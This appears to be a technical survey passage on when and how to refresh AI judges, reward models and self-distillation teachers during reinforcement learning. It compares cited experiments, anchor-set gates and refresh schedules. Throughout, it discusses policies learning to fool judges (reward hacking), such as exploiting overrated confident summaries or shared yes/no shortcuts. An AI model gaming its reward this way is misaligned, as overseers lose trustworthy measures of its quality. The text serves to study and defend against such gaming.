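A self-teacher resembles a target network even more than a self-judge does, because it supplies training targets instead of scores. It also has an advantage over a self-judge, because its extra information can include something the policy hasn't learned.

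#### Copying at intervals

In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on multiple-choice chemistry questions. They gave the teacher a successful answer from the same group of attempts if there was one. They compared 12 schedules over 100 steps, then ran some of them for 300.

| Teacher | Accuracy after 100 steps | After 300 steps |
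| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied every step | Run stopped early | – |
| Copied every 2 steps | 22.5% | – |
| Copied every 3 to 20 steps (six intervals) | 59.6–67.3% | – |
| Copied every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0% |
| EMA, η = 0.96 | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Frozen | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Copied only after passing checks | – | 80.6% |

After 100 steps, copying the policy into the judge every 50 steps looked like the best schedule. In the longer run, accuracy under this schedule fell from 74.4 percent to zero around step 189 and never recovered. Guo and colleagues repeated the long run with three random seeds on chemistry and three on biology, and the schedule collapsed in all six runs. It did not collapse on physics or on a tool-calling task, but it finished below the version with checks on both.

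The 100-step test was a poor guide because only the refresh at step 50 could affect the result. The next refresh came on the last step. Short tests of the two-screen model were misleading for the same reason.

Guo and colleagues blame the collapse on the timing of one refresh. At step 150, the refresh copied the policy into the teacher all at once, while the policy's outputs were unusually erratic. The teacher then reinforced the problem, and later refreshes copied an even worse policy. The EMA teacher had the same average age, about 25 steps, and avoided a sudden collapse, but the outputs of the policy trained with it became steadily more random and accuracy stopped improving.

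Their solution is to refresh the teacher only if three conditions hold:

- a minimum number of steps has passed since the last refresh;
- the average reward has risen by a set amount since then;
- the longest recent answers are not too long compared with the average.

On chemistry, this rule refreshed the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130 and did not refresh it again. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 80.6 percent during the last 170 steps, while the teacher was frozen. In Co-rewarding-II, the copy similarly changes mostly early in training and is nearly frozen later.

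The reward condition mattered most. Without it, the run refreshed six times and collapsed at step 218. But the reward in these experiments came from known answers. A self-judge that used its own scores for this check could pass by becoming more lenient, so the rule needs some trusted labels to work for a judge.

#### Copying at every step

In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their teacher always saw a verified solution, and they updated it at every step. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way reached an average accuracy of 65.97 percent on four sets of competition problems, compared with 41.04 percent with a frozen teacher. Averaged and periodically copied teachers also led to lower accuracy than the teacher updated at every step.

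They explain the frozen teacher's failure by its predictions on wrong answers. At the end of a wrong answer, it assigned a 94.5 percent probability to stopping there, even though it had been given the correct solution. Where the policy had begun to reconsider with a word such as "Wait", the teacher assigned that word a probability of only 22 percent, which discouraged the habit the policy needed to learn. When the teacher was updated along with the policy, it also assigned much more probability to reconsidering.

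The length of the answers may explain why copying at every step worked here and failed for Guo and colleagues. Answers grew much longer in both cases, but Guo and colleagues limited them to about 8,000 tokens, and their run passed that limit by step 10 and had to stop. Yin and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens in their tests, and the average rose from about 3,900 to 17,600. Long answers were useful on these problems. The original model scored 62.1 percent without this training when Yin and colleagues turned on its built-in reasoning mode, which also writes at length. The moving teacher may therefore have mostly taught the policy to use an ability it already had.

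#### Other comparisons

An averaged teacher worked best in three other projects. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that training diverged when the current policy was its own teacher, while a frozen teacher was stable but did not incorporate the policy's progress. *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains models to share personal information only where appropriate, ranked the three kinds of teacher in the same order. In *VISD* (2026), a video-reasoning project, copying the policy into the teacher every ten steps caused larger and more abrupt updates than averaging, which gave the best final reward.

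Two papers got their best results with a frozen teacher. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) transfers a model's safe behaviour from widely used languages to others. An EMA teacher with η = 0.95 made both safety and general ability collapse severely. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy learns to sound more confident, becomes the teacher and then teaches even more confidence. The answers got shorter and less accurate.

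The purpose of the training may account for some of the disagreement. If a model already behaves safely in English, a copy of it can serve as the teacher from the start, and updating that copy can only do harm. If the policy is learning something new, a frozen teacher can't pass it on. This explanation fits most of the results, but it was proposed after they were known, and no experiment has tested it.

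The projects also updated their averages at different speeds. With η = 0.95, the weights averaged into the teacher are about 20 steps old on average, while *It Takes Two* settled on η = 0.999, which makes them about 1,000 steps old. In that project, 0.9999 was too slow, and 0.99 sometimes gave better final scores but made training less stable. A slower average might have worked in the other two projects, where a fast one failed, although even η = 0.99 slightly reduced general ability in the multilingual project.

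### Why lag can't correct a shared error

Suppose a policy answers a question wrongly 60 percent of the time and correctly 40 percent. The wrong answer's lead, measured in log-odds, is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The judge is a copy of the policy, identical at the start, and it rewards whichever answer it favours. Assume that each training step therefore adds 2 percent of the copy's current lead to the policy's lead. The versions below differ only in how the copy follows the policy.

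| Copy | Steps until the policy is wrong 90% of the time |
| --- | --- |
| Current policy | 86 |
| Hard copy every 50 steps | 118 |
| EMA, η = 0.99 | 142 |
| Frozen | 221 |

More lag slows the error but never reverses it. The wrong answer leads in the starting policy, so the copy rewards it and its lead grows. Each later copy is one of these policies or an average of them, so the wrong answer leads there too. Even a frozen copy keeps rewarding the wrong answer, though its confidence in that answer doesn't grow.

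As in the earlier example with three answers, the update doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so lag slows good learning just as much.

Hwang and Hwang (2026) proved a similar result for training on agreement with the current policy in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. In their model of a single problem, the policy almost always settles on whichever answer was most likely at the start, unless something keeps its answers varied. Adding a term that encourages variety and treats all answers alike can keep the correct answer from disappearing, but it never changes which answers are more likely than others, so it can't correct a wrong majority.

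Both calculations treat each question separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. If most labels are right, training on them can improve the model's general method, and the model may then correctly answer some questions it used to get wrong. This is probably how the EMA copy's labels became more accurate in Co-rewarding-II without any outside information.

A self-judge can correct its errors by learning from other prompts only if the errors differ from prompt to prompt. If it overrates confident summaries on every prompt, it has no prompts from which to learn otherwise. Using a lagging copy of the policy as the judge only gives the developer more time to notice the bias and get outside labels to correct it.

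## Setting a refresh schedule from these cases

A developer who refreshes a judge has to decide when to update it, how to install the new version and whether to test that version first. Two more systems are relevant to these decisions. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on grades from a copy of itself and monitors when those grades stop being useful. HarnessRL (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge's weights fixed but rewrites its scoring criteria during training, and tests each rewrite before accepting it.

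| Case | What changes | How often | Source of new information | Frozen version run? | Every-step version run? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | Target network | 10,000 steps | Game rewards | No | Yes | Beat every-step |
| Sarr | Judge in a toy world | 10 policy updates | None | Yes | Yes | Beat both |
| *J-Zero* | Reward model | 15 Solver steps | How each answer was written | Yes | No | Beat frozen |
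| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model | 1 or 400 batches | Larger reward model | Yes | Yes | Both beat frozen |
| Cooper | Reward model | Every step | Known answers | Yes | Yes | Beat frozen |
| Co-rewarding-II | Voting copy of the policy | Soft update | None | Yes | Yes | Beat both |
| Guo and colleagues | Self-teacher | After passing checks | Correct answers | Yes | Yes | Beat both |
| RecurSE | Checker copied from the judge | Every step | None in the reward | Yes | Yes | Beat frozen, if stopped in time |
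| HarnessRL | Scoring criteria | After passing a test | A model's analysis of recent answers | Yes | No | Beat frozen |

In every case that included a frozen version, some moving version did better. This probably overstates the benefit of refreshing, because most of these papers were written to present a moving judge. Two of the self-distillation projects got their best results with a frozen teacher.

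Updating at every step worked for Cooper and RecurSE but did badly for Sarr, Co-rewarding-II and Guo and colleagues. Few of these cases tried more than one interval, so they give little evidence about which interval is best.

### A judge trained on its own grades

Outside labels can explain why Cooper stayed stable, but RecurSE's reward uses none. Its main experiment trains a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to judge answers against a list of criteria. The judge explains its reasoning and gives a yes or no for each criterion. A copy of the judge, called the checker, then grades that reasoning, and this grade is the only reward. After every training step, the checker receives the judge's new weights.

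When the checker answered yes or no, as the judge did, any update that made "yes" more likely in the judge also made it more likely in the checker. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73 percent. When the checker gave a grade from 0 to 4 instead, accuracy rose from 72 to 79 percent. Some failures of every-step copying may therefore come from a shortcut that the two roles share, and a developer can try to remove that shortcut before adding lag.

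Liu and colleagues also trained the judge with a frozen checker:

| Checker | Hard criteria | Medical answers | Summaries (correlation with people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60.8% | 82.5% | 0.422 |
| Frozen, best checkpoint | 62.7% | 85.0% | 0.442 |
| Frozen, end of run | 61.3% | 76.0% | 0.454 |
| Copied every step, best checkpoint | 73.7% | 85.9% | 0.441 |
| Copied every step, end of run | 75.9% | 82.9% | 0.345 |

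At the best checkpoints, copying every step led by 11 points on the hard criteria, which resemble the training tasks, but by only 0.9 points on medical answers and not at all on summaries. By the end, it was well behind on summaries. The comparison did not include a lagging checker, so refreshing every ten steps might have done better than either method tested.

Accuracy on the hard criteria would have been a poor guide to when to stop, because it was still rising after the judge had started to get worse elsewhere. The checker's grades gave a better warning. Their average error fell from 1.64 to 1.03 by step 130, then rose to 1.32 by step 200. Every ten steps, Liu and colleagues measured both on 100 prompts with human-verified labels and combined them:

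index = (accuracy + 2 × (1 − grading error / 4)) / 3.

Grading error has double weight because training learns from differences between grades, and each grade in a difference has its own error. Stopping at the index's peak, step 130, gave a judge that beat the starting model on all four outside benchmarks, while stopping at the highest accuracy, around step 180, gave one that beat it on two. In a second run with a Gemma model, both rules gave the same step.

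The index fell only from about 0.74 at step 130 to 0.70 at step 200, which is still within the 95 percent interval at step 130 (0.685 to 0.797). Testing every version on the same prompts cancels some of this noise, but 100 prompts is a small set for detecting a slow decline.

### When to update

The simplest trigger for a refresh is a fixed number of steps. The developer can order labels in advance and repeat the schedule exactly in another run. But the policy can change by different amounts over the same number of steps, so an interval that suits one learning rate may be far too long for a higher one.

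A developer can adjust for this by measuring the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that supplied the judge's latest training answers. The estimate requires only a copy of the older policy and a sample of recent answers. The judge is due for a refresh when the divergence passes a set limit.

That limit doesn't carry over well between judges. Wang's 0.5-billion-parameter policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats of KL divergence from its starting point when it began to fool the 3B Qwen judge. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats when it began to fool the 7B judge. The distances differ by a factor of 2.3, almost as much as the step counts, which differ by a factor of 2.6.

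KL divergence can also miss a narrow exploit. A flaw that spreads from 0.1 to 3.7 percent of answers adds only about 0.1 nats. If it reaches 60 percent, it adds 3.5 nats, but by then most of the answers are bad.

A fall in the judge's accuracy is a more direct trigger for a refresh. A fixed set of anchor prompts and answers can't reveal a fall between refreshes, because neither the judge nor the answers change. The policy has to write new answers to the anchor prompts, and the developer has to get trusted labels for them, which is easier for mathematics than for essays.

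The check doesn't need many answers. Wang's 3B judge, for example, went from accepting 27 percent of wrong answers to accepting 49 percent at onset. With 100 wrong answers per check, an alarm set at 38 percent would go off by chance in about 1 percent of checks while the rate was still 27 percent, and would miss a rise to 49 percent about as often.

A sensible default is to schedule refreshes by step count and refresh early if this alarm goes off. If fresh trusted labels cost too much, KL divergence is a reasonable substitute for the alarm.

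### Installing the new judge

A hard copy suits a separate judge that the developer retrains on new labels, because the developer can test and store each version and restore it if something goes wrong. A soft update creates a new judge at every step, so a 300-step run would need 300 tests.

Soft updates also delay corrections. Suppose a retrained judge no longer overrates confident summaries. With η = 0.99, the judge in use would have moved only 18 percent of the way to the retrained judge's weights after 20 steps, and the policy would still receive most of the undeserved reward.

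If the developer trains each new judge from scratch, averaging may not work, because the weights of two independently trained networks don't generally correspond. If the new judge started from the old one's weights, the developer could average the two once and test the result like any other candidate.

The case for soft updates is stronger for a self-judge because there is no correction to delay. A gradual update also limits the damage if the developer copies the policy at a bad moment, as happened at step 150 in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. The developer can still test the averaged copy at intervals and go back to an earlier one.

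### Testing before the switch

A gate accepts a new judge only if it does no worse than the current one on the anchor set. The best-known gate comes from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its training games came from the best network so far. After every 1,000 training steps, a new network played 400 games against that network and replaced it only if it won more than 55 percent of them.

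Under AlphaGo Zero's strict gate, a network only as strong as the current one would pass about 2 percent of the time, and one that wins 52 percent of games in the long run would pass about 10 percent. The gate therefore rejected many small improvements to avoid promoting networks that had won by luck.

Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped the gate. It updated a single network continually and always generated games with the latest weights (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The match shows that strong play didn't require a gate, but not that removing it helped, because the two programs also differed in other ways.

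The rules of Go determine who won each game, so even after a bad update, the results of new games are accurate and help to correct it. Plenty of accurate outside labels at each refresh could correct a judge in a similar way, so a judge that gets them might manage without a gate. A self-judge has no comparable source of correction, so AlphaGo Zero, which used a gate, is the better precedent for it.

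#### HarnessRL's test

HarnessRL uses a frozen 31-billion-parameter Gemma model to judge answers against a list of criteria for each task. The same model, given different instructions, looks for criteria that reward superficial features and proposes rewrites. A component called the critic then grades the same eight answers under the old and new criteria. Because the answers and the judge stay the same, any change in scores comes from the rewrite or from grading noise.

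The critic accepts a rewrite of such a criterion only if it lowers the average score by 3.1 to 28 points out of 100. The lower limit comes from grading the same answers repeatedly under the same criteria; 95 percent of the differences were smaller than 3.1 points. The upper limit, which rules out drastic changes, is the typical gap between the best and worst answers in a group. Each rewritten criterion must also distinguish some answers from others. If three attempts fail, the old criteria stay.

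A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 49.8 on five outside benchmarks with the full system, 45.9 without the critic and 43.9 with fixed criteria. In the last 100 steps, 14.1 percent of accepted rewrites undid a recent rewrite when there was no critic, compared with 1.6 percent when there was. The critic also tests changes to task selection and to the policy's hints, so testing criteria may account for only part of the critic's 3.9-point gain.

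Each step took about 1.6 times as much computing time as a step of ordinary GRPO, and the critic accounted for half of the extra time. But the system reached its best outside score at step 250, while GRPO needed 475 steps and slightly more computing time in total.

Setting the limits from measured noise is worth copying. However, the critic uses no trusted labels, so its results can show that new criteria are stricter on these answers but not that they are more accurate. An anchor set provides evidence of accuracy.

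#### What belongs in the anchor set

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* is a good example of keeping an anchor separate from training. The correct answers never appeared in a prompt to the judge or policy and never affected the reward.

In the same experiments, judgments cut off by the length limit counted as rejections, and in one set-up they made up as much as 12.5 percent of the total. A new judge that writes longer explanations could fail a gate for this reason alone, so the developer should count unreadable verdicts separately.

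The set should include several kinds of task as well as answers that the judge scores highly, because RecurSE's judge kept improving on familiar criteria while getting worse elsewhere.

### A 300-step run

Suppose that in a pilot run, the policy starts to fool a frozen judge at about step 40. For the main run of 300 steps, the developer refreshes the judge every 20 steps, half the pilot's figure, in case hacking starts unusually early, as it did in one of Wang's runs. The main run then has 15 refreshes. The last comes after training, so that judge is used only to evaluate the final policy.

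The anchor set contains 1,000 pairs of answers with trusted labels, and the first judge picks the better answer in 80 percent of them. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.3 percentage points.

If the developer tested two judges on separate sets of this size, the error on the difference between them would be 1.8 points. Using the same pairs for both is more precise, because pairs on which the two judges agree cancel out. If 10 percent of verdicts change between versions, the error on the difference is about

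√(0.10 / 1,000) = 1 point.

Now suppose every new judge is slightly worse than the one it would replace. The table compares a strict gate, which rejects any measured drop, with a lenient one, which allows a drop of up to two points. The total is the average loss of accuracy over 15 refreshes.

| True loss at each refresh | Strict: chance of passing | Strict: total loss | Lenient: chance of passing | Lenient: total loss |
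| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| 0.5 points | 31% | 2.3 points | 93% | 7.0 points |
| 1 point | 16% | 2.4 | 84% | 12.6 |
| 2 points | 2% | 0.7 | 50% | 15.0 |
| 3 points | 0.1% | 0.1 | 16% | 7.1 |

Over the whole run, the lenient gate could let the judge's accuracy fall from 80 percent to 65 percent, even though it looks reasonable at any single refresh, since a two-point drop is twice the standard error.

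The strict gate limits the loss but rejects half of the new judges that are as good as the old one. Some of the rejected judges would be better on the policy's latest answers, which the anchor set may not contain. With 14 refreshes during training, there is a 94 percent chance of at least two rejections in a row. One judge would then stay in use for at least 60 steps, well past the point where the pilot's judge failed.

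A better rule is to keep the two-point allowance but also compare each candidate with the *first* judge. If the two eventually disagree on 30 percent of pairs, the standard error of that comparison is about 1.7 points, so the developer could reject any candidate that scores more than 3.5 points below the first judge. A steady loss of half a point per refresh would reach this limit after about seven refreshes, and the total loss would stay near 3.5 points instead of reaching 7. Using 4,000 pairs would halve all the standard errors.

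#### Regressions that an average hides

Even with a large test set, overall accuracy can barely change when a new judge gets much worse on one kind of pair. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 pairs test whether the judge overrates confident summaries, and a new judge gets ten more of them wrong than the old one did. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by one point, and the lenient gate would pass the new judge 84 percent of the time. Accuracy on those 50 pairs falls by 20 points, or about 3.5 standard errors. The developer should therefore set a separate limit on the accuracy drop for each known weakness.

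The gate will miss an exploit that isn't in the set. After each refresh, the developer can reserve some newly labelled answers as a supplementary test, and run the older judges on it too to keep the comparison fair. The original 1,000 pairs should stay unchanged.

Trying several candidates at each refresh also weakens the gate, because the highest-scoring of four equally good judges will appear about one point better than it is. The developer can check whether the gains were real with a second anchor set, used only once, at the end.

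Rejecting a new judge leaves the old one in place, and the policy can still exploit it. The developer could immediately collect more labels and retrain the judge, then pause policy training if the second attempt also fails.

### Stored data and costs

GRPO normally uses each batch of answers once, so after a refresh the developer mainly has to rescore or discard stored DPO pairs.

The developer should also keep every version of the judge and, at each switch, have the old and new versions score the same few hundred answers, so that changes in the judge's standards can be told apart from changes in the policy. On one HarnessRL task, the average reward fell from 100 to 32.8 between steps 130 and 260 as the criteria became harder, while a stronger model's rating of the answers rose from 58.1 to 61.0.

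In the 300-step example, the main costs would be:

- **Labels:** At 500 new pairs per refresh, 15 refreshes need 7,500 pairs, and the anchor set needs another 1,000.
- **Judging:** Testing 16 judge versions on 1,000 pairs, with the answers in both orders, takes 32,000 judgments. If the policy writes 512 answers per step, scoring them takes about 154,000, so the gate adds roughly a fifth.
- **Memory:** An 8-billion-parameter judge takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing all 16 versions takes 256 gigabytes of disk space, but only the current judge has to stay loaded, plus a candidate during tests.

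Copying the weights takes little time by comparison. In RecurSE's largest run, which used a 27-billion-parameter model, it took about 1.2 seconds of a step that lasted around a minute.

### Signs that the interval is wrong

These signs suggest that the interval is too short:

- The new labels contain very few answers that the current judge gets wrong.
- Changed verdicts on the anchor set are as often new mistakes as corrections.
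- Many verdicts switch back at the next refresh.
- The policy's true quality dips after each change of judge and has barely recovered by the next one.

These suggest that it is too long:

- The judge accepts a growing share of wrong answers between refreshes.
- Its scores keep rising while accuracy on fresh trusted labels stays flat.
- The new judge scores the same recent answers much lower than the old one did.
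- Most answers share a feature that the judge overrates by the time the refresh comes.
- The judge gives nearly the same score to every answer to a prompt, although people can still tell them apart.

If signs from both lists appear together, changing the interval probably won't help. If the judge makes new mistakes at every refresh and the policy can still exploit it, the judge needs better labels or more capacity.
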